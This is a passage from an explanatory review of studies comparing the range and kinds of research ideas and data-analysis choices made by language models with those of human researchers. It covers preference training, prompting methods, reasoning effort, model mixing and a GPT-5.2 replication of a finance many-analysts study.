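A model that prefers bridges can still write precise ideas. A judge model rated each idea from 0 to 3 on how precisely it identified a limiting factor, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60, slightly above the human 2.56. Its text was also less generic than the human text. Yet 58.7% of its machine learning ideas were motivated by a bridge. Qwen3-8B was less precise and more generic, and the judge flagged 20.6% of its ideas as superficial combinations. Better models may therefore write more precise proposals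 but still propose the same kinds of study.

### Predictions of no effect

Models propose bridges too often, and Bao and colleagues found that they propose *null hypotheses* too rarely. A null hypothesis here is an explicit claim that two things are unrelated, such as that a treatment has no effect or that two groups do not differ. Researchers given such a claim would test whether an accepted effect exists.

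The study drew on 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. OpenAI's model o3-mini extracted the research puzzle, the factual background and the authors' hypotheses from each. In one example, the background is that some lenders give small loans to groups whose members are all liable if one defaults. The puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more reliably than individual loans, and the authors' hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure one another.

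Bao and colleagues then gave 26 models only the puzzle and the background and asked for hypotheses. To make sure beforehand that neither text gave away the authors' hypothesis, they had a model rephrase 1,000 human hypotheses 20 times each. They found that 95% of the rephrasings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with the original, so they discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence at least that similar to the authors' hypothesis.

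Human researchers rarely proposed null hypotheses, and each of the 26 models proposed them even less often (*p* < 0.001). The models included two "deep research" systems, which search the web before answering and could have looked up which effects were in doubt. Because null hypotheses are rare in both groups, their absence hardly affects a measure of overall diversity and has to be checked for separately.

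A program detects null hypotheses by looking for words such as "no effect", which it learned from 2,000 example sentences that o3-mini wrote. It made about five errors per thousand on these sentences. That would be excellent for a common category, but if only 1% of hypotheses were null, false alarms at that rate could inflate the count by half. If such errors affected human and model text equally, they could not create a gap between the two, and they would make a real gap look proportionally smaller. The program might also miss null hypotheses that researchers express in unusual ways, which would make the human rate look lower than it is.

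The wording of the puzzles is a more serious problem. Asking why groups repay loans more reliably assumes that they do, which leaves little room to answer that they don't. Authors can question an assumption in their own field more easily than a model that has just been given it as background. Models may therefore propose fewer null hypotheses partly because they accept the question's premise, and a prompt that asked whether the effect exists could produce more of them.

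Bao and colleagues also ran a survey, inviting 112,101 authors to judge hypotheses that the models had generated for the authors' own papers. The 6,749 who took part were about 6% of those invited, but they resembled the rest in age, productivity, citations and earlier use of AI. Each received the five hypotheses that differed most from one another, with at least two from reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before they answer) and two from other models. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on its novelty, its feasibility, the probability that it was true, and their willingness to adopt it. After exclusions, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 authors remained.

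The scientists did not rate human hypotheses in the same way, so their ratings cannot show whose ideas are better, but they do show which AI ideas scientists would pick. Scientists were more willing to adopt a hypothesis the more it resembled their own, even among hypotheses they rated equal in quality. A 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with a 0.34-point rise in perceived probability and a 0.32-point fall in perceived novelty. Probability also had more than twice as much weight as novelty in their decisions. If scientists choose from a model's list in this way, they are unlikely to make up for the kinds of idea that the model leaves out.

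### How fair are the comparisons?

All three studies compared ideas that a model produced on request with ideas that people had already turned into papers. None gave human researchers the same task as the models. The human ideas had therefore been through months of work, while the models' ideas were first thoughts. Researchers often find out only by running the experiment that a component fails, and they then present its replacement as the paper's idea. This could account for some of the human lead in *replace* and *decouple*.

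Papers also leave out some of the ideas that researchers consider. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to extract findings from about 100,000 articles in over 150 political science journals. Among the articles that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in the abstract, while over 90% highlighted significant results. A null finding differs from a null hypothesis, but researchers who expect trouble publishing null findings have little reason to propose null hypotheses. Researchers probably consider more null hypotheses than their papers contain, which would make the true gap between humans and models larger than the one Bao and colleagues found. Bao and colleagues used preprints, which removes the influence of reviewers and editors but not researchers' own decisions about what to write up.

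The filter could work in the opposite direction for bridges. Reviewers at selective conferences may reject a plain combination of two known methods as too small a step, so researchers may think of many more bridges than they publish. Chen and colleagues took all their human ideas from selective conferences and one selective journal, so they cannot rule this out. They could test it by applying their labels to proposals that people wrote before doing any experiments, such as those that Si and colleagues collected from 49 experts. The twelve-field comparison is less likely to have this problem because it drew on a broad index of the literature.

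Many of the human papers also date from 2023 or later, when researchers could have used language models. Any such help would make the human ideas more like the models' and so reduce the measured gaps.

For science as a whole, it is fair to compare one model with thousands of authors, because thousands of authors may all consult the same few models. A single laboratory's ideas, though, would also be less varied than those of a whole field. Using several models would not remove the biases. Any mixture of the nine models that Chen and colleagues tested would still produce between 47.1 and 64.2% bridges, because an average cannot lie outside the range of its parts. By the same reasoning, a mixture of the 26 models would still propose too few null hypotheses. Mixing can increase the spread of ideas, but model ideas in the twelve-field comparison were still less spread out than those in human papers,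 even though they came from five models and five frameworks. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from models without reasoning were more similar to one another than human hypotheses were. Hypotheses from reasoning models were more varied, but the data are insufficient to tell whether they were as varied as human ones.

The three studies don't show whether a model's ideas span a narrower range than those of one experienced researcher. That comparison would require many ideas from each of many individuals, which none of the studies has.

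The strongest objection to the result on bridges is that Chen and colleagues selected the starting papers by working backward from the human idea, so the human idea naturally fits them. They gave the model the same papers without explaining why they belonged together, and connecting the papers is a sensible response to that. The original prompt even described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas".

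Chen and colleagues tested two parts of this objection. When they removed the references to synthesis from the prompt, the share of bridges fell from 49.7 to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52.2 to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When they replaced the abstracts with model-written summaries of the full papers in a sample of 1,000 cases, the share rose from 45.6 to 55.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.9 to 52.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. So neither the wording nor a lack of detail explains the preference. In both tests, though, the models were still given a set of papers and told to find one idea in it. A model that started from a single paper or a failed experiment might propose fewer bridges. The null-hypothesis result does not have this problem, because Bao and colleagues gave the models no papers to combine.

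Finally, language models did much of the labeling. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models under test, assigned the categories. Two of the researchers checked its labels for 150 papers. Their agreement with it, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods. These figures may be too high, because the researchers saw the model's label before judging whether it was acceptable, and they had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories. Even so, random labeling errors could not explain the difference between 12% and 50%.

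A systematic difference in how the two sets of ideas were described is harder to rule out. The program that extracted the human ideas was told to state how each paper departed from earlier work, while the models were told to find gaps across several papers. The first instruction favors verbs like *replace* and the second favors verbs like *integrate*, so the comparison of verbs is less reliable than the comparison of categories. The difference in instructions may also explain why the judge flagged 0.0% of the human ideas as superficial combinations, which is suspiciously low for more than 11,000 papers.

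The twelve-field comparison applied the same extraction to human papers and AI ideas, and its measures of spread and distance don't depend on categories. Its labels for new questions are less certain, because three models used as annotators all agreed in 74.0% of cases. Only Bao and colleagues asked authors whether a model had summarized their work correctly. Of those who answered, 98.6% were satisfied with the summary of their hypotheses and 99.7% with that of the puzzle and background.

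## Why do the ideas cluster, and what widens them?

Researchers who answer the same question have read different papers and watched different experiments fail. All samples from one model come from the same learned probabilities. Suppose a large pool contains equal numbers of ideas from *m* sources. The expected distance between two random ideas from the pool is

$$D = \frac{1}{m}\,D_{\text{within}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) D_{\text{between}}$$

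where $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between two ideas from the same source and $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average for two different sources. If fifty people contribute equally, 98% of the weight falls on differences between people. If one model answers one prompt, *m* is 1 and the second term disappears. A model's pool can therefore look narrow beside a crowd's even if the model is as inventive as a typical member of the crowd.

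One model's answers are very similar to each other, and separate models often arrive at similar ideas. Researchers have looked for the reasons in how developers train models and in what users put in the prompt.

### Training on human preferences

A model first learns to continue text, which produces a *base model*. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people rate familiar text too highly, and that this bias is enough to narrow a model's output. They write the rating of answer *y* to request *x* as

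$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability of producing it, and α is the extra credit that raters give to typical answers. The last term is noise. Training looks for new probabilities π that earn high ratings without moving too far from the base model:

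$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β sets the penalty for moving. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the exponential is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the base model's probability raised to the power γ. Lowering the temperature to 1/γ also raises probabilities to the power γ, but it does so for each token rather than for whole answers.

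To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and tested whether the more typical answer got a higher helpfulness rating. It did, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. The table applies α = 0.57 to three equally good research ideas, with two illustrative values of β.

| | Base model | β = 0.57, so γ = 2 | β = 0.1, so γ = 6.7 |
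|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 50% | 65.8% | 96.6% |
| Idea B | 30% | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| Idea C | 20% | 10.5% | 0.2% |
| Effective number of ideas | 2.63 | 2.00 | 1.07 |

If the penalty for moving is weak, even a mild preference for typical ideas among raters makes idea C almost disappear. The real γ of any commercial model is unknown. The estimate of α depends on the rating scale, and it uses the average probability per piece of text, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

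Direct evidence comes from Tulu 3, a family of open models with a public version from each stage of training. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the mean cosine distance between the 70-billion-parameter model's answers fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference training. Some of the fall came before preference training, when the model learned to imitate example answers, so raters' tastes can't be the whole cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation training can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data, and that some models produced more varied answers than the data they were supposed to match.

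Sharpening also doesn't easily explain why models propose so many bridges between separate lines of work. Bridges make up 12.1% of motivations among human ideas, less than the 14.3% that an even split over seven kinds would give. If a base model reproduced the human shares and training sharpened them category by category, bridges would become rarer. Base models may already produce more bridges than people do, or bridges may follow such a standard template that each individual one is very probable and sharpening favors it. Applying the same labels to ideas from a base model and from its preference-trained version would help decide between these explanations.

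### The papers in the prompt

Many systems for generating research ideas first show the model some papers. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, measured the effect with 45,000 ideas from ten open-weight models on 15 machine-learning topics. They compared five ways of choosing papers, such as selecting them by similarity to the topic or taking them from a core paper's references. Each method supplied ten sets of eight papers per topic, and each model wrote five ideas per set. The models also wrote ideas from the topic alone as a baseline.

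In the four models from 2025, ideas based on the same set of papers were 5.6 to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without papers. When the researchers pooled the ideas from all ten sets, four of the five methods of choosing papers gave 10.2 to 18.1% more diversity than using no papers. The fifth method, whose sets of papers were the most alike, gave about the same diversity as using no papers. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were similar, with a mean distance of 0.273 without papers. With papers chosen for similarity to the topic, the mean distance was 0.230 within a set and 0.328 across sets.

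The researchers then removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's probabilities changed for the text of each part of a finished idea (motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan). In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers accounted for the largest change in all four parts. Order also mattered. Even after shuffling, the first paper in the list had 21.7 to 34.5% of the total influence, compared with the 12.5% it would have had if influence were evenly split. Groups of ideas that relied on more varied papers were also more diverse (*r* = 0.70), but this correlation doesn't show that forcing a model to use other papers would help.

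Changing the papers between samples is therefore a better way to get variety than drawing more samples from the same papers. But the benefit over using no papers may be shrinking. In the four model families that Wang and colleagues followed from 2025 to 2026, papers raised the pooled distance by 0.015 on average in the older versions and lowered it by 0.015 in the newer ones. Most of this change occurred because the newer versions produced more varied output when given only a topic.

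### Does more reasoning help?

Results conflict on whether longer reasoning makes a model's ideas more varied. The largest study, *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* (ICML 2026), collected over 300,000 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The topics were keywords from *LiveIdeaBench* (2024), a benchmark whose own prompt asks for an idea of at most 100 words based on a single keyword. From low to high effort, the mean distance between ideas for the same keyword rose by 13 to 36%. The findings held with three embedding models and two judge models that compared ideas in pairs.

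Bao and colleagues also found more variety with reasoning, but they compared models with one another. For the same paper, hypotheses from the five reasoning models differed more from each other than those from the 19 models without reasoning. This doesn't show that a single model varies more between samples when it reasons. Part of the evidence is the spread of points after the embeddings were compressed to two or three dimensions, which can distort distances.

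Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they switched on the "thinking" mode of two models. For Qwen3-8B, the share of bridges rose from 49.7 to 71.1%, the share of ideas with synthesis as the main method rose from 38.7 to 52.2%, and the normalized entropy of motivations fell from 0.658 to 0.481. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, bridges rose from 52.2 to 59.1% and entropy fell from 0.683 to 0.620. The individual ideas did not get worse, and for Qwen3-8B the share that the judge flagged as superficial combinations fell from 20.6 to 11.0%.

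| Study | Models | What the model received | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort* | Three frontier models | One keyword | Low to high effort | Embedding distance up 13 to 36% |
| Terwiesch and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 and its reasoning variant, R1 | A request for products | Without to with reasoning | Embedding distance up from 0.700 to 0.752 |
| Wang and colleagues | Four open models of 30 to 35 billion parameters | A topic, usually with eight papers | Reasoning off to on | Embedding distance down from 0.424 to 0.413 |
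| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Four to eight papers | Thinking off to on | Bridges up by 21.4 and 6.9 points |

Different measures could account for much of the conflict, because embeddings respond strongly to topic and only weakly to the kind of contribution. Suppose two ideas are 0.5 apart if their topics differ, and another 0.05 apart if their kinds differ. Without reasoning, a model spreads its ideas evenly over four topics, half of them are bridges, and the rest fall evenly into six other kinds. The mean distance is

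$$0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.708 \times 0.05 = 0.410$$

With reasoning, the model covers eight topics, but 71% of its ideas are bridges:

$$0.875 \times 0.5 + 0.482 \times 0.05 = 0.462$$

The distance rises by 12%, close to the low end of the ICML result, while the concentration on bridges grows as much as it did for Qwen3-8B. The two findings could therefore both be true of the same set of ideas. Labeling the ICML ideas with the seven kinds of motivation would show whether both hold there.

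Different measures can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Wang and colleagues also used embedding distance and found that reasoning slightly reduced diversity in three of their four models. The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. A bare keyword leaves the topic open, so a model that reasons longer has time to discard its first idea and try another. Given a set of papers, the model may use that time to work out how they connect. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues switched reasoning on, the gap between diversity across sets and diversity within a set widened from 0.077 to 0.090, averaged across the five methods.

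The models also differ. The ICML study used frontier systems, while the two studies that found narrowing used mostly small open ones. Chen and colleagues did include Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in their main comparison, but they didn't vary the amount of reasoning for either. Raising reasoning effort from low to high may also have a different effect from turning reasoning on. Wang and colleagues excluded the least likely 5% of continuations when reasoning was on but left this setting at its default when reasoning was off. That difference alone could explain part of the decrease, which was only 2.6%.

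Having a model reason more is therefore a sensible way to get ideas on more topics from a short, open prompt. It's a poor remedy for the surplus of bridges, though, because the only direct evidence on kinds of contribution suggests that more reasoning produces more bridges.

### What prompts can do

Zhang and colleagues used their account of preference training to design a prompting method called *Verbalized Sampling*, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities. A request for one joke about coffee will most likely produce the most typical joke, while a request for five jokes with their probabilities will most likely produce a varied list. When asked to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times out of 100. With Verbalized Sampling, it answered "California" five times and named 20 different states.

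In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several answers with their probabilities, raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of a plain request. Much of this gain comes from asking for several answers at once. Going by the scores, a list without probabilities achieves 66% of the gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, single requests scored 1.83, lists 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had no consistent advantage over asking for all the answers at once. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, and a request with probabilities covered 87.2%.

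For research ideas, the ICML study found that Verbalized Sampling at low effort gave at least as much embedding diversity as the ordinary prompt at high effort on the groups of keywords it compared. The low-effort setup used 80 to 100% fewer reasoning *tokens*, the pieces of text a model writes while it thinks. The saving doesn't include the text of the ideas. The study also found that changing the prompt and changing the effort led to recognizably different sets of ideas, so a researcher might reach more ideas by using both.

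The study's other prompting method was Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*, in which the model writes a random string and then derives its answer from it. For example, the model might list ten possible projects and use the string to choose which one to develop. Sakana AI reports that this outperformed other approaches on NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are. In its main findings, the ICML study attributes the savings in reasoning to Verbalized Sampling, not this method. A random string can spread choices more evenly across the options the model lists, but it can't add new ones.

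Other prompts change the starting point. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several of these with GPT-4o on their product task. The students' ideas for that task had a mean distance of 0.773.

| Prompt or procedure | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|
| Random personas, such as a nursing student who works nights | 0.757 |
| A problem taken from a student's idea, for which the model finds a new solution | 0.739 |
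| Random constraints, such as a product that folds flat into an envelope | 0.735 |
| Drafting ideas, then revising them to be more different | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| Plain request | 0.679 |
| Making each idea "bolder", twice | 0.575 |

Randomness helped most when it was relevant to the task. A night-shift nurse persona helped more than a sonnet because the nurse has needs that other students don't, while the sonnet is unrelated to products. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of them converged on the same features, especially scents. More eccentric personas, including Martians, moved the ideas away from the human ones, but the ideas still formed clusters.

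*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that combining personas with instructions to work in steps gave the highest diversity. Personas made a model draw on different areas of knowledge in different samples, but within each persona the model became more fixated on similar ideas. Instructions to work in steps reduced this fixation.

None of these studies tested personas on research proposals at the same scale, and a persona may matter less when the prompt already contains eight papers. The closest equivalent in research is to vary the papers, data or failed experiment that the model starts from. A prompt could also address the narrow range of contributions directly by requiring one idea that replaces a failing component, another that separates two confused effects and a third that predicts no effect. Chen and colleagues only removed the references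 to synthesis from their prompt, which is a much weaker intervention.

### The cost in quality

The ICML study found no detectable decline in originality, feasibility or clarity with either more reasoning or Verbalized Sampling. But the raters were language models, which are poor at detecting such a decline and could miss a moderate loss of quality in the more unusual ideas. Bao and colleagues compared three judge models' scores with those of scientists who had rated hypotheses for their own papers, and no correlation exceeded 0.35. The judges also gave most hypotheses similar scores, somewhat above the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.307 between their judge's quality scores and the average scores of three PhD students on 20 ideas.

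When increasing diversity did lower quality, the loss was modest or depended on how strongly researchers applied the method. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with poems, asking for up to 20 candidates at once increased diversity and lowered quality. Showing papers to the 2025 models raised their average score for significance from 7.05 to between 7.13 and 7.29 out of 10, but lowered feasibility from 6.06 to between 5.47 and 5.84. Among the students' product ideas, those farthest from any AI idea appealed least to potential buyers, so a model that also generated ideas like those might produce weaker ideas on average.

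Lower average quality matters little to someone who can easily discard the bad ideas, but researchers often can't, because finding out that an idea is bad may take months of work.

### Mixing models

Terwiesch and colleagues also pooled equal numbers of product ideas from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pool's mean distance was 0.763, not significantly below the students' 0.773. The four models on their own averaged 0.736, so the formula for pooled sources gives the distance between ideas from different models:

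$$D_{\text{between}} = \frac{0.763 - 0.25 \times 0.736}{0.75} = 0.772$$

Two ideas from different vendors' models were about as far apart as two random ideas from the students. Pooling the models improved only slightly on the best single model, GPT-4 Turbo (0.756), but substantially on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.682). Here, pooling mainly protected against relying on a narrow model.

Research ideas based on the same papers leave less room for such gains. Ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average similarity of 0.83, which shows that the two models respond alike to the same input. Mixing them might still help if repeated ideas from either model alone are even more similar. Tests comparing a mixture with a single model have had conflicting results. When 12 frontier models proposed extensions of a paper, using several added little, but a mixture of three models needed less guidance than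 Claude Fable 5.1 alone to reach the ideas of prominent deep-learning papers.

Choosing models from different companies may not make much difference. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company proposed more similar hypotheses than models from different ones, possibly because companies now use similar training data and methods. Before paying for several models, a researcher can generate about twenty ideas from each on the same input, then compare the distances between ideas from the same model with the distances between ideas from different models. If these are about equal, the money is better spent on a wider choice of starting papers.

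## How do AI analysts' choices compare with those of 164 human teams?

In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the assignment that 164 teams of finance researchers had completed for *Nonstandard Errors*, a study that Menkveld also led. They collected 158 sets of results from the model. GPT-5.2 took far fewer analysis paths than the teams did, and its estimates were usually closer together.

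The assignment has six hypotheses about trading in a European stock index future, each stating that some quantity did not change over time. For each quantity, the analyst chooses how to measure it, then estimates its average yearly change in percent and a standard error. Huang and colleagues call any systematic difference from the human results an AI "error". The word is misleading because such a difference can be an improvement.

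### How the AI runs worked

The exchange operator Deutsche Börse supplied the trade records in confidence, so the researchers could not send them to OpenAI. They gave GPT-5.2 the human teams' instructions, a description of every variable and the first ten lines of one file. GPT-5.2 used these to write a Python program, which the researchers ran on their own computers. If the program crashed or failed to produce a valid estimate and standard error for all six hypotheses, GPT-5.2 received the error message and revised the code, up to eight times. It therefore never examined the full data and could not reconsider an estimate that was valid but implausible.

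GPT-5.2 identified each program's analysis path by reading the finished code in a separate process. For each fork listed in the human study, it chose one main option from the list, cited lines of code as evidence and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. If no option matched, it chose the closest. The process that wrote the programs never had access to this list.

GPT-5.2 might have known about the human teams' choices from its training, because a version of *Nonstandard Errors* had been online since November 2021. The researchers told it not to draw on that paper, and it could not search the web. To check whether it remembered the paper, they gave it the first half of several passages and asked it to continue. The real abstract goes on to report that 164 teams took part and that peer review brought their results closer together. GPT-5.2's version mentioned neither fact and instead proposed a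 framework for measuring the uncertainty that researchers' choices create. For a passage about the participants, it made up figures on their careers.

The model had evidently not memorized these passages word for word, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it could still have learned what the paper says. They argue that such knowledge would have made its choices more like those of the human teams, but that is not true of every choice. *Nonstandard Errors* also warns that a method popular among the human teams gives badly biased results, and a model that had learned this would avoid the method, as GPT-5.2 did.

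### The choices for market efficiency

The first hypothesis is that market efficiency did not change. In an efficient market, past prices do not help to predict the next price change, so prices follow a *random walk*. The variance of returns then grows in proportion to time. The *variance ratio* tests this by comparing returns over a long interval with returns over a short one:

$$\text{VR} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{long}})}{k\,\operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{short}})}$$

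Here *k* is the number of short intervals in a long one, about 21 if the short interval is a trading day and the long one is a month. The ratio is 1 for a random walk, and a value far from 1 indicates inefficiency. An analyst can also use *autocorrelation*, which measures how well past returns predict later ones.

After choosing a measure, the analyst has to turn its values into a yearly trend. The *trend-stationary* model fits a straight line to the values and uses its slope. The *relative-change* model averages the percentage changes from each period to the next. The *log-difference* model averages the changes in the values' logarithms instead.

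The list for this hypothesis has seven forks:

- whether to remove the first and last 30 minutes of each trading day (2 options)
- whether to exclude the weeks in which contracts expire (2)
- whether to leave outliers alone, delete them, or replace them with a less extreme value (3)
- whether to compute the measure for each day, week, month or year (4)
- which of the three trend models to use (3)
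- whether to use the variance ratio or autocorrelation (2)
- which return intervals to compare, from seconds and minutes up to days and months (5)

Multiplying the options gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440 paths.

| Choice for market efficiency | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trend-stationary model | 36% | 100% |
| Relative-change model | 58% | 0% |
| Log-difference model | 6% | 0% |
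| Any treatment of outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Removal of opening and closing periods | 24% | 0% |
| Exclusion of expiry weeks | 16% | 1% |
| One value of the measure per day | 32% | 1% |
| One value of the measure per year | 45% | 75% |
| Variance ratio as the measure | 63% | 71% |
| Daily returns compared with monthly returns | 10% | 67% |

The effective number of options at the model fork is

$$\frac{1}{0.36^2 + 0.58^2 + 0.06^2} \approx 2.1$$

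for the human teams and exactly 1 for GPT-5.2. The human teams did not all analyze the data thoughtfully while the model followed a habit. Most of them left outliers alone, for example, and most kept the opening and closing periods. But at each of these forks a sizable minority did something else, and GPT-5.2 almost never did.

These differences multiply over a whole path. If choices at the seven forks were independent, two random human teams would take the same path about once in 208 comparisons, and two random AI runs about once in six. By that estimate, the 158 AI runs were about as varied as if the model had chosen evenly among six of the 1,440 paths.

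Huang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's choice at one fork predicts its choices at others better than it does for humans. The strongest correlation, 0.83, is between comparing daily with monthly returns and computing one value per year. All 106 runs that compared daily with monthly returns also used yearly values, so the correlation is as high as the shares of the two options allow. Accounting for the correlations between choices further lowers the effective number of AI paths, from about six to about four.

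This bundle arises because a month contains only one monthly return, so an analyst who needs the variance of monthly returns has to use a longer period. The human teams faced the same constraint, and all 16 that compared daily with monthly returns also used yearly values. Their correlation is only 0.37 because so few teams made this comparison. The difference between 0.83 and 0.37 therefore doesn't show that the model combines options more rigidly than people do. For the hypothesis about clients' share of trading volume, several human correlations exceeded 0.2 but no AI correlation did.

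That hypothesis involves fewer decisions and has only 288 paths, but GPT-5.2 again used the trend-stationary model every time and never treated outliers. It computed the share for each month in 82% of runs, compared with 21% of human teams. It varied more than the teams on one decision, measuring volume in euros in 51% of runs and in number of contracts in the rest, whereas 70% of teams counted contracts. This variety had almost no effect on the results because the clients' share is nearly the same in either unit.

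### How the estimates differed

The table shows the yearly changes that the human teams reported in their first-stage results and those that the AI runs reported. A *realized spread* is the profit that traders earn by posting standing offers for others to accept, and a *market order* accepts the best standing offer immediately. *Trading revenue* is what clients gained or lost by trading, relative to the amount they traded. The last two columns show the width of the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which contains the middle 80% of estimates.

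| Quantity | Median, AI | Median, human | IQR, AI | IQR, human | Middle 80%, AI | Middle 80%, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2% | −1.1% | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Realized spread | −0.2% | 0.0% | 8.4 | 7.5 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7% | −3.3% | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Realized spread paid by clients | −0.8% | 0.1% | 5.9 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
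| Clients' use of market orders | 0.5% | 0.0% | 4.1 | 0.8 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0% | 0.0% | 4.5 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

Measured by the IQR, the AI estimates were closer together than the human teams' for three hypotheses, equally spread for one and further apart for two. Measured by the range of the middle 80%, they were closer together for five of the six. GPT-5.2 therefore differed from the human teams mainly in producing fewer extreme results, as its more typical results were not consistently closer together.

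The exception is clients' use of market orders. This should be one of the easiest quantities to measure, because the records flag market orders. But a tenth of the AI estimates were yearly increases of 120% or more, and the highest was 981%. One possible cause is that the flag exists only from November 2009, while the data cover 17 years. If a program counted all earlier trades as something other than market orders, its results would show a jump from zero and therefore a huge yearly increase. The prompt mentioned the date, but GPT-5.2 could not look at the early files. An analyst who plotted the series would probably notice the jump.

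Huang and colleagues also found that the AI and human medians were further apart on the more complex hypotheses. The gap was 0.9 points for market efficiency, 0.9 for the spread that clients paid and 1.0 for trading revenue, compared with 0.4 and 0.5 for the two simple hypotheses. The realized spread on all market orders was an exception, a complex hypothesis on which the medians differed by only 0.2. The gaps are also small compared with how much the estimates varied. For market efficiency, a typical human team's estimate was further from the human median than the AI median was.

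The gap of 0.4 for clients' share of volume is more noticeable because almost all the AI estimates were −3.7%. This hypothesis also had the largest statistic, 73.5, on the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. The difference was significant for every hypothesis except the one about the realized spread. On a simple question, then, the model's answers can be nearly identical to one another but slightly different from most human answers.

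The choice of return intervals helps explain the difference in results for market efficiency. Menkveld and colleagues found that almost all analyses of very short intervals, such as seconds and minutes, showed declining efficiency, while those comparing daily with monthly returns were split about evenly between a rise and a decline. GPT-5.2 compared daily with monthly returns in two thirds of its runs, so its median was close to zero.

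The yearly ratio was also a poor choice for detecting a trend. It uses hardly any of the information in the trade records, and a variance estimated from one year's 12 monthly returns has a standard error of about 43% of the true variance, even if the returns are normally distributed.

### Which choices account for the differences?

To find out which forks mattered most, Huang and colleagues first matched each team and each AI run to the closest of the listed paths, then replaced its reported estimate with the one they calculated for that path. This step removes the effect of anything the list leaves out, such as a programming mistake or an unusual way of handling missing data.

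They then tested one option at a time with a *quantile regression*, which in this case only compares the percentiles of two groups. It works as follows for the relative-change model and the median:

1. Divide the recomputed estimates into those from paths that use relative changes and those from all other paths.
2. Subtract the median of the second group from the median of the first. The result is −2.83, in units of the estimates' IQR.
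3. Subtract the human share of the option from the AI share. Using unrounded shares, the result is −0.58.
4. Multiply the two numbers to get about 1.64.

The product is large only if an option changes the estimates and the two groups use it at different rates. If either condition fails, the product is zero. Repeating the calculation with the 25th and 75th percentiles shows how the option affects the spread of the estimates.

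The researchers first tried the method on simulated data with two forks. The first shifted the estimates by 8 and the second by 2, and the simulated humans and AIs differed by 20 percentage points at each fork. The method correctly identified the first fork as more important, giving it a score of 1.61 and the second a score of 0.50.

For the median estimate of market efficiency, the model fork had the highest scores, with 1.64 for relative changes and 1.42 for the trend-stationary model. Comparing daily with monthly returns scored 0.47, computing daily values scored 0.25, and leaving outliers untreated scored 0.20. For the spread, computing daily values had by far the highest score. Paths with daily values had a much lower 25th percentile than other paths but almost the same median.

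These scores describe associations and cannot be added up. GPT-5.2's tendency to use the trend-stationary model largely overlaps with its tendency to avoid relative changes, so adding their scores would count much of the same effect twice. Daily values also score high for spread mostly because many human teams combined them with relative changes, and they don't cause this problem when used with a trend-stationary model.

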